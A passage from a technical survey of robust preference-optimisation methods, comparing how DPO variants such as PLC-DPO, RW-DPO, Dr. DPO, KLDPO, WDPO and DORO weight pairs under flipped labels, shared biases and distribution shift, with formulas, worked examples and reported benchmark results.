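wDPO caps extreme values instead, and handles different types of noise separately. The effect of a cap depends on where it applies. A cap on the gradient weight, as in DPO-COV, leaves an extreme pair pulling at the level of the cap. A cap on the loss removes the pull altogether, because the loss no longer changes with the margin.

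### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

A suspect pair may still be informative. If its label is simply backwards, the reversed label is correct, and if the two answers are equally good, the model should learn to be indifferent. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair between these possibilities. Their method, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Standardise the margin with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins, $z = (m-\mu)/s$.
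2. Score three states, where $\pi_c$, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_t$ are fixed starting weights:

$$\ell_{\text{clean}}=\log\pi_c+\frac{z}{\tau_1},\qquad \ell_{\text{flip}}=\log\pi_f-\frac{z}{\tau_1},\qquad \ell_{\text{tie}}=\log\pi_t-\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

3. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum, which gives shares $q_c$, $q_f$ and $q_t$ that add up to 1.
4. Mix three losses in those shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = q_c\,L(m)+q_f\,L(-m)+q_t\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).$$

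5. Train on $(1-k)\,L(m)+k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$, where $k$ grows with the largest of the three shares.

The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so it pushes both positive and negative margins toward zero. During a warm-up, $k$ is zero and training is plain DPO. Afterwards, $k$ can rise to 0.85 in the default settings, which use $\tau_1=0.55$ and $\tau_2=1.15$. Cho and colleagues describe the shares as training weights, not as calibrated probabilities that a label is wrong.

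Suppose the three starting weights are equal. At $z=-2$, the flip share is 0.99, and 84% of the loss falls on the reversed label. The remaining DPO term still affects training because its gradient is large when the model contradicts the recorded label. The two terms balance at a margin of about −1.7. If the model's margin is below that, training on the pair raises it, towards the recorded label.

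The standardisation in the first step is riskier. As training succeeds, most margins and their running mean become positive. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with $m=0.5$ has $z=-0.5$ and a flip share of 0.70. PLC-DPO then trains this pair towards the opposite label, even though the model agrees with the recorded label.

The tie state is not very selective either. Cho and colleagues mixed pairs with equal scores into UltraFeedback and computed tie shares with a model trained on the original data. The tied pair had the higher tie share in 62% of comparisons with an ordinary pair, where chance is 50%. The flip share identified ties slightly better, at 66%. On MultiPref, the average tie share was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and only 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

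### RW-DPO: full weight unless the model disagrees

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from October 2026, leaves most pairs alone. It gives each pair its own reliability $w_i$, and minimises

$$\sum_i\Big\{-\log\big[w_i\,\sigma(m_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\big]+P(w_i)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate, $1-w_i$, for every pair. A weight of 1 gives DPO, a weight of one half removes the pair, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. Without the penalty $P$, training could accommodate any label the model contradicted by lowering that pair's weight. The penalty is zero at $w=1$, rises steeply as $w$ first falls below 1, and stops rising below a saturation weight $w_{\text{sat}}$. Small reductions from full weight therefore incur a large penalty relative to their benefit, but the penalty for a complete reversal is finite.

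The method starts from a plain DPO fit with every weight at 1, then alternates between updating the weights and training the model. It divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread, without subtracting the mean, so a negative $z$ always means that the model contradicts the label. If $z\ge 0$, the weight is 1. Otherwise the published update simplifies to

$$w \leftarrow \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{v}{1+v}\cdot\frac{1}{1-e^{-|z|}}\Big\},\qquad v=(e^{c}-1)\,\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\log w}{\log w_{\text{sat}}}\Big).$$

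The setting $c$ is a threshold, and on the first pass only pairs with $z<-c$ lose weight. A lower weight then makes $v$ smaller, which can lower the weight further on the next pass.

Suppose $c=1$ and $w_{\text{sat}}=0.3$. The weight of a pair at $z=-1.5$ drops to 0.81 and settles at 0.71. The weight of a pair at $z=-3$ falls through 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24, then becomes exactly 0 because 0.24 is below the saturation weight. The threshold between reduced weight and reversal is $z=-1.87$.

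The next table compares gradient weights. A negative weight pushes the model away from the recorded label. The table uses $\alpha=14$ for ROPO, $\gamma=1$ for the density-power loss, and the example settings above for RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, with margins that have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The pattern down each column matters more than its overall scale, because rescaling a column acts like changing the learning rate.

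| Margin on the recorded label | DPO | ROPO | Density-power | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Reversing a label at $m=-4$ has almost the same effect as dropping the pair, because the model already ranks the answers in the reversed order and learns little from the reversed label. Most of the benefit comes from removing the wrong label's gradient weight of 0.98.

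RW-DPO has a consistency theorem for a model whose margins are weighted sums of fixed features. Even if a constant share of labels is wrong, the estimated direction approaches the true one and the clear flips get a weight near zero. The theorem requires typical margins that grow faster than $\log n$, an initial fit that points in roughly the right direction, and a smaller cut than any reported experiment used. A further result covers some larger cuts, including the one in the example above, but not the settings used for language models.

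### What the simulations show

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* used simulations, where the true preferences and the flipped labels are known exactly. It generated datasets of 2,000 or 8,000 pairs with 10 or 50 features, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, and ran each configuration 100 times. It tuned every method using clean validation labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

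With random flips, the average relative error was 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.385 for the exact likelihood with one flip rate for all pairs, and 0.63 for DPO. (Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the size of the true ones.) Weighting pairs individually therefore barely reduced the error compared with using one flip rate when the flips were uniform.

RW-DPO's gain over DPO was also almost entirely in the size of the margins. Random flips shrink DPO's margins but, in these simulations, don't change their direction, which determines how the model ranks answers. The angle between the estimated and true parameters was 0.38 radians for both methods.

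When no labels were flipped, RW-DPO did clearly better than the single-rate methods. Its error was 0.18, close to DPO's 0.16, while the exact likelihood had an error of 0.31 and rDPO 0.45. RW-DPO keeps the weight at exactly 1 for pairs that fit the model, so its correction adds little error when the labels don't need correcting.

Another simulation tested whether the methods could identify wrong labels by flipping 5% or 10% of labels, all on clear-cut pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, so 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels, so 35% of its flags were right. The centred margins probably explain many of the false alarms.

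Trimmed logistic regression, a much simpler method, did just as well here. It drops the pairs with the largest losses, as ROPO's filter does, and found 94% of the flips with a precision of 95%. But it drops pairs even when no labels are flipped, and in that case its relative error rose to 0.72, the worst of any method.

Label reversal contributed little to these RW-DPO results, because tuning mostly favoured settings that only reduce weights. When the settings allowed reversal, RW-DPO reversed 27% of the flipped labels if flips could occur at any margin above 1.5, and 85% if they occurred only above 4.5. In both cases, at least 98% of the reversals were correct.

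A bias tied to the features was much harder to correct. The simulation made label flips more likely along a feature direction unrelated to the true preference, and skewed the features so that the flips biased DPO. The average angle error was 0.59 for DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.15 with the true labels. RW-DPO therefore removed about 6% of the error that the flips added. It removed 28% when 10% of labels were flipped, 4% at 30% and none at 40%.

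### Weighting single tokens

A rejected answer can contain correct steps, and a chosen one can contain a mistake, so some methods weight the parts of an answer separately. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) minimises an upper bound on how much flipped labels change the average gradient. This gives the token at position $t$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,g_t}$, where $\eta$ is the pair's flip probability (not a source's reliability), $g_t$ is the size of the gradient at that position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $\eta$ is unknown and $g_t$ takes a lot of computation, PORT instead ranks all the tokens in a batch by log-probability and uses the gap between the ranks of the rejected and chosen tokens at position $t$. This requires no extra backward pass or reward model. But the tenth word of one answer need not correspond to the tenth word of the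 other, so the gap at a position can be arbitrary. The derivation also assumes that a weight stays the same if the two answers swap places, but the rank gap changes sign.

### When the model has learned the same mistake

All these methods check labels using a model trained on those same labels. Random flips can stand out because they conflict with the pattern in the other pairs, but a shared bias is itself a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs and the labellers always choose the longer one. Then 30% of the labels are wrong, but the rule "longer wins" fits all of them. A model that learns this rule has a positive margin on every pair, so no label looks wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes the same problem in geometric terms and notes that RW-DPO stays near such a fit if it starts there.

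A strong but incomplete bias can be worse. Suppose that when the shorter answer is better, only one label in five favours it. The longer answer then gets 94% of all labels, and a model that scores by length alone gives it a margin of 2.75. The other 6% are all correct, and they are the only labels that contradict the model. Dropping or reversing them would remove the remaining evidence against the length rule.

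A sound initial fit prevents this, but plain DPO does not always provide one. The DPO fit should point in the right direction when label flips are unrelated to content and the features are distributed symmetrically. Errors that depend on content can make it point in the wrong direction, even when they affect a minority of labels. A better starting point then has to come from another source, such as a model trained on trusted labels.

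A longer warm-up on the same noisy labels did not make flipped pairs easier to identify. With 20% of labels flipped at random, Cho and colleagues found that a flipped pair had a higher average flip share than an untouched one in 73% of comparisons, whether the warm-up took 7% or 30% of training. The flip share also predicted disagreement with a separate reward model fairly well (78% on the same scale), so it does not only reflect the model's own errors. But a reward model can share a dataset's preference for length, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors.

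Detection was much weaker when the flips were placed on hard pairs. At a flip rate of 5%, the flipped pairs had an average flip share of 0.07 and the others 0.28, although the flipped pairs should have had the higher share. Detection reached chance level at a flip rate of 20% and 59% at a rate of 30%. Some of the untouched labels may also have been wrong, which makes these figures harder to interpret, but at the low rates most of the correction clearly went to pairs that had not been flipped.

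A second epoch makes the margins larger and can make random flips easier to find. In RW-DPO's language-model runs with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the second epoch raised the precision of the flags from 17–42% to 24–50%. (RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO's win rate in these runs, with settings that never reverse a label.) But a second epoch also gives the model more time to memorise wrong labels. Liang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, the losses on flipped and correct labels became more alike from the first epoch to the second. More training on biased labels also cannot expose the bias, because the training strengthens the pattern that hides it.

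Learned weighting replaces the fixed formula with a small network that assigns the weights. Each training step in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026) takes a trial step with the language model on the weighted loss, then updates the network to improve the result on a separate objective.

If that objective uses clean labels, the method can in theory correct any kind of error. The ideal weights make up the difference between the true and recorded log-odds. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time but the dataset records 74%, labels for that answer need 3.2 times the weight of labels against it. This also works for a length bias, because the clean labels reveal it. The theorem assumes that the weights can depend on the pair in any way and that the clean labels cover every kind of pair. But the network takes only the sum and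 the difference of the two answers' implicit rewards as input, so it can't give two pairs different weights just because their lengths differ.

The practical version also needs no clean labels. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back. If the model is at least 60% confident in its verdict on the original prompt, the method rewards it for giving the same verdict on the back-translated prompt. This favours judgements that do not depend on the prompt's exact wording. But the two answers stay the same, so a model that prefers the longer one can easily give the same verdict both times.

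The method was tested only with random flips, using Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH. On TL;DR, GPT-5.1 preferred the method's answers to DPO's on 61–62% of prompts at every flip rate from 20% to 40%, counting ties as non-wins. On Anthropic-HH, the figure was 65% with 20% flips, 74% with 30% and 41% with 40%, though at 40% the method still won more often than it lost. The network distinguished correct from flipped labels less well as noise increased. On TL;DR, the average weights of correct and flipped labels were 0.72 and 0.33 with 20% flips, and 0.56 and 0.41 with 40%. On Anthropic-HH with 40% flips, they were 0.52 and 0.50.

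A fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$, which gives the same gradient as the sigmoid loss, did about as well as the network on TL;DR with 30% flips, but was 12 points behind with 40%. Giving the network clean labels for its separate objective improved the win rate slightly in two of the six settings and lowered it in the other four, by up to nine points. This is a weak test of clean labels, because random flips already stand out from the other pairs. Clean labels would mainly help against a shared bias, which none of these runs included.

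## Distributionally robust optimisation over preference pairs

The methods in the last section detect individual bad comparisons. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses the possibility that the dataset as a whole may not match the situation the model will face. It trains the model to do well on the worst dataset among those close to the training dataset. Several DPO methods described as DRO have similar formulas but weight the data in opposite directions, so they protect against different problems.

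### The worst nearby distribution

Let $P$ be the distribution of recorded preference pairs and $\ell$ the DPO loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under $P$. DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell_\theta].$$

The distributions $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$ form the ambiguity set, and $\rho$ is its radius. The inner maximum finds the distribution on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimum trains the model against it. Dong (2026) points out in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the measure of distance $D$ matters as well as the radius, because it determines which shifts the set contains.

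A common choice for $D$ is the KL divergence. With $n$ pairs, each of weight $1/n$ in the data, the inner problem is to choose weights $q_i$ that maximise $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ subject to $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho$ and $\sum_i q_i=1$. Give the first constraint a multiplier $\tau$ and the second a multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\tau\,[\log(nq_i)+1]-\mu=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

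The worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply, and a larger radius means a lower temperature. Putting these weights back into the objective gives the worst-case loss,

$$\min_{\tau\ge0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}.$$

In practice developers often fix $\tau$ and never specify $\rho$, so the radius changes as the losses spread out during training.

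For example, three pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 have margins of 2.3, 0.4 and −2.9. At $\tau=1$ their weights are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.88, which raises the average loss from 1.2 to 2.7 and corresponds to a radius of 0.65. At $\tau=10$ the weights are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40, and the radius is below 0.01.

### Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues proposed Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO) in their study of pointwise and pairwise noise. They begin with a new reading of $\beta$. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising it over all models within some KL radius $\rho$ of the reference model, and $\beta$ is the multiplier on that constraint:

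$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)}{2\rho}}.$$

If rewards have a variance of 1 under the reference model, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta=1$ and a radius of 50 to $\beta=0.1$. The formula is exact for normally distributed rewards. For others it is an approximation that works best at small radii. A poor reference model calls for a wider search and therefore a smaller $\beta$. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason a smaller $\beta$ helped against pointwise noise.

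For wrong labels they apply a similar construction to the preference pairs. Let $h=\log\sigma(m)$ be a pair's log-likelihood, the negative of its DPO loss. Dr. DPO looks for the nearby distribution with the highest average $h$. With a temperature $\beta'$ in place of the radius, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big],$$

and each pair has a weight proportional to $e^{h/\beta'}$. For the three pairs above, at $\beta'=1$, the weights are 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03.

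Standard DRO puts 88% of the weight on the third pair, while Dr. DPO puts 3% on it. The weights differ because the two methods maximise quantities with opposite signs. DRO maximises the loss over nearby distributions, whereas Dr. DPO maximises the log-likelihood, which selects the distribution with the lowest loss. Dr. DPO is therefore a best-case method, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. In their toy example, a correct label has $h=-0.1$ and a flipped one has $h=-1.0$. At $\beta'=0.1$ nearly all the weight goes to the correct label, which lowers the average loss from 0.55 to 0.10. They call this a worst-case distribution, but the worst case would put all the weight on the flipped label and raise the average loss to 1.0.

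The sign also affects their guarantee. They state in a theorem that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a sampling error, is an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution in the set, including an ideal one with correct labels. The proof bounds $h$ from above, but $h$ is the negative of the loss, so the proof bounds the loss from below, up to a constant. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correctly labelled data.

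Dr. DPO is still well justified as a defence against wrong labels. At the default setting, $\beta'=1$, the exponential of $h$ is $\sigma(m)$, and the loss is $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$. Minimising this over the whole dataset also minimises the average sigmoid loss, $1-\sigma(m)$. Nishimori and colleagues showed that random flips at any single rate below one half do not move that loss's minimum, so Dr. DPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. It also takes only one extra line of code, to replace the batch's average loss with the formula above.

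### KLDPO and WDPO

A model's users may want different things from the people who labelled its training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this shift with two methods. Both use the standard worst case but measure distance differently.

Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) uses the exponential weights derived above. At each step it computes each pair's DPO loss $\ell_i$, gives the pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, and updates the model on the weighted sum of the losses.

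Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures the cost of moving probability from one example to another. Its ambiguity set can therefore contain altered examples as well as new weights on the existing ones. Searching over altered texts is impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation. If example $z_i$ moves a small distance $\delta_i$, its loss rises by at most about $\delta_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|$. When the mean of $\delta_i^2$ can be no larger than $\rho^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest possible rise in the average loss, and WDPO adds this to the DPO loss:

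$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}}=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2}.$$

The penalty discourages models whose loss changes sharply when an example changes slightly. Text is discrete, so computing this gradient requires a continuous representation such as word embeddings. The gradient of the loss equals $\sigma(-m)$ times the gradient of the margin. Pairs that contradict the model therefore tend to add more to the penalty here too, but $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1, whereas KLDPO's weights grow exponentially.

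Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for log-linear policies, the same simplified class as in robust DPO's theorem. With probability $1-\delta$, WDPO's estimate $\hat\theta$ and the best robust parameters $\theta_\rho$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\rho\|^2\le\frac{1}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$K$ is the largest possible loss, $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ measures how well every distribution in the ambiguity set covers the features. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs rather than four times as many. KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest loss to the lowest temperature.

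The proof has a gap because it applies a bound for a fixed parameter vector to $\hat\theta$, which depends on the data. A bound that holds for all parameter vectors at once should give the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, but with a constant that grows with the number of parameters. A more practical limit is that $\theta_\rho$ is the best robust policy for the distribution of recorded labels. If those labels are wrong, more data bring the estimate closer to a policy that is robust around the wrong preferences.

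### Shifts in the prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address changes in prompts after training, as when a model trained mostly on casual chat has to answer reasoning questions. They use total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, a total weight of $\rho$ moves from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. For the three pairs above, $\rho=0.2$ gives weights of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. In a batch of 50 with the same $\rho$, the ten pairs with the lowest losses would lose all their weight, and the pair with the highest would have 11 times its usual share.

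Mandal and colleagues compute these weights for each training batch and apply them to reward models, DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. For log-linear policies, they prove that robust DPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible robust loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with batches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs.

That batch size looks too small for rare cases. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. At $\rho=0.2$, the worst-case average loss over the whole population is 0.68, because total variation allows a fifth of the weight to move to the rare pair. A batch of 1,000 will almost never contain that pair, so the estimate will almost always be 0.1.

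The weights are meant to address a shift in prompts, but they depend only on each pair's loss, so they don't distinguish a difficult prompt from a wrong label. Narrower ambiguity sets can separate these cases. DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), varies only the label probabilities, while group-robust methods vary only the weights of known groups.

### What opposite weights do to a wrong label

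In both Dr. DPO and KLDPO, the new weight multiplies DPO's factor, $\sigma(-m)$. With both temperatures at 1, a pair's gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ for Dr. DPO and to $e^{-m}$ for KLDPO. The table shows this weight relative to that of a pair with a margin of zero.

| Margin on the recorded label | DPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 54.6 |
| −1.5 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 4.5 |
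| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Like Hölder-DPO, Dr. DPO gives a pair little weight when its label strongly contradicts the model. Under KLDPO, the weight before normalisation grows without limit as the contradiction gets stronger. In the earlier example, where one label in ten is wrong and the margins are 2, the wrong labels supply 10% of the total weight under Dr. DPO, 45% under DPO and 86% under KLDPO.

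The temperatures also change how strong a preference the model learns. Suppose each pair has many labels, the model can fit every pair separately, and the recorded labels for a pair have log-odds $s$. Setting the gradient to zero gives these margins:

$$m_{\text{DPO}}=s,\qquad m_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=\frac{s}{1-1/\beta'}\;\;(\beta'>1),\qquad m_{\text{KLDPO}}=\frac{s}{1+1/\tau}.$$

Dr. DPO learns a larger margin than the recorded preferences imply, and KLDPO learns a smaller one. In the earlier example, flips reduced a 90% preference to a recorded 74%, and DPO learned a margin of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20. Dr. DPO with $\beta'=2$ would learn 2.09, and KLDPO with $\tau=1$ would learn 0.52. Dr. DPO comes close to the true margin only because this $\beta'$ happens to suit this flip rate. With clean labels and the same $\beta'$, it would learn 4.39, twice the true margin.

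At $\beta'=1$, Dr. DPO pushes every preference towards certainty. Below 1, it can also reinforce a model's mistake. At $\beta'=0.5$, which Wu and colleagues give as an example of a conservative setting, training lowers the model's margin for an answer that 74% of labels favour if that margin is already below −1.05.

The right direction depends on why some labels contradict the others. Suppose 90% of the labels favour detailed answers and 10% favour concise ones. The 10% might be mistakes, in which case everyone wants detail, or they might come from people who like concise answers and will later make up half of the users. The next table gives the average DPO loss in each case, using the margins from the formulas above.

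| Method | Margin for detail | Loss if the 10% are mistakes | Loss if the 10% grow to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.2 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Dr. DPO ($\beta'=2$) | 4.4 | 0.01 | 2.21 |
| KLDPO ($\tau=1$) | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Dr. DPO does best if the dissenting labels are mistakes and worst if they reflect a growing group, while KLDPO does the reverse. The training data are identical in both cases, so tuning on those labels cannot show which method to use.

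### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch on Anthropic-HH, reversing up to 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | 40% flipped |
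|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, beating robust DPO by 1.7 to 2.7 points. It led plain DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40%, so most of that lead was present without added flips. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead without added flips to errors already in the dataset. It could also come from the shape of the loss, as with the sigmoid loss in Nishimori and colleagues' tests.

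The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, although its accuracy fell by seven. Random errors should not improve a model's answers, so some of its 12.7-point lead over DPO at that flip rate may be luck. In a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7, the lead was 8.2 points with 40% of labels flipped and 5.3 points with none flipped. The KL divergence from the reference model was 8.0 for Dr. DPO and 8.3 for DPO, so Dr. DPO did not win by moving further from the reference.

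Dr. DPO also had a higher win rate on a larger model, Llama-2-13B (63.7%), than robust DPO (60.5%) and DPO (59.1%). On TL;DR, its lead over DPO was 17 to 25 points at sampling temperatures up to 0.75, and 6 points at a temperature of 1. It helped less when Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens in Anthropic-HH, where its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points above DPO's.

The clearest evidence on how worst-case weighting performs when labels are flipped comes from ordinary classifiers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with two forms of DRO, using a small neural network and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the loss over the worst-fitting share of the data, while $\chi^2$-DRO limits the squared changes in the weights.

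Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy, which DRO is meant to help. This was true whether groups were defined by race or by sex. Accuracy also fluctuated between epochs under both forms. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser did not cause these problems. When Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training records that ordinary models fitted worst, both forms of DRO became accurate and stable.

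That test alone does not prove that wrong labels caused the problem, because some of the removed records were probably correct but difficult. To test this more directly, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This harmed ordinary training only slightly, but it made both forms of DRO unstable again and much less accurate. *Contextures* (2025) presents the same evidence and also concludes that outliers harm DRO far more than ordinary training.

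### Tests with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues tested a change in preferences without added label errors. They trained GPT-2 on labels from a reward that mixed two emotions, fear and anger, with nearly all the weight on fear. They then scored the model with rewards that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training reward and got much worse as anger gained weight. KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level, as the theory predicts for methods that give up some performance on the training preferences to protect performance on others.

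In a second test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers separately for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Each set of labels combined two qualities with equal weight. They then scored each model on five measures, three of which were not used in its training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three pairs of qualities used in training.

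The largest gains came in a test where the shift is less clear. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They evaluated the trained models on six public benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics and reasoning. The table gives three of these scores and the average of all six, in per cent.

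| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B: DPO, stopped early | 48 | 8 | 35 | 28 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 | 29 |
| WDPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 52 | 9 | 34 | 29 |
| Llama 3B: DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 | 39 |
| WDPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34 |
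| Llama 8B: DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 37 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42 |

WDPO has no 8B result because its second gradient computation was too computationally demanding. KLDPO had a large advantage in instruction following and, for the bigger models, in mathematics, but it lost eight points in multistep reasoning at 8B.

KLDPO may have done well mainly by staying closer to the starting model, rather than by being robust to a shift in preferences. DPO's mathematics score was lower at 8B than at 1B, which suggests that DPO damaged an ability the larger model already had. The test also used extremely low temperatures. At $\tau=0.01$, a pair whose loss is only 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so each step trains on little more than the worst-fitting pairs. By the formula above, the learned margins would shrink to about a hundredth of DPO's. The comparison leaves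 out the starting models' own scores, which would help to test this explanation.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, then tested it on other datasets. For reward models, the best radius, $\rho=0.2$, raised average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 72.3% to 72.9%, a gain about the size of the standard errors over five runs. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Larger radii reduced average accuracy, to 61.0% at $\rho=0.4$ and 46.4% at $\rho=1$, where all the weight in each batch goes to the worst-fitting pair.

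They also highlight a 23-point gain on one set of reasoning questions at $\rho=0.4$, but this came from a single training run. The five-run average for all reasoning questions at that radius was 52.1%, far below the standard model's.

Robust DPO training tolerated large radii much better:

| Method | Unified-Feedback (same source) | HHH Alignment (new source) | MT-Bench (new source) |
|---|---|---|---|
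| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| $\rho=0.2$ | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| $\rho=0.4$ | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| $\rho=0.8$ | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| $\rho=1.0$ | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Accuracy improved most on the source that the model had trained on. A method that guards against distribution shift would normally lose some accuracy on that source and gain some on others, so the weights may simply have made training more effective. With PPO, the results were mostly unchanged. The best setting, $\rho=0.1$, raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why DRO should help with reasoning in particular.

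### Guarding against both problems

A developer may face wrong labels and a changing population at the same time. For this case, Zhai and colleagues propose Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO). In each batch, it drops the small share $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses, then applies DRO to the rest. If it dropped the third of the three pairs above, the exponential weights on the other two at $\tau=1$ would be 0.40 and 0.60.

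On CelebA, a dataset of labelled photographs of faces, ordinary training classified hair colour correctly for 54% of the worst-off group. CVaR raised this to 66%, and its DORO version raised it to 72%. On comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, the figures were 65% with ordinary training, 64% with CVaR and 68% with DORO, with uncertainty of two to four points. Training was also steadier with DORO than with CVaR. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, though it was only 0.7 with ordinary training.

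These results depend on information that preference datasets often lack. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model using validation data with known groups, and found it very hard to choose well without knowing the groups. The developer also has to set $\varepsilon$. Zhai and colleagues' theory requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least the true noise rate, but accuracy on CelebA fell when it was too high.

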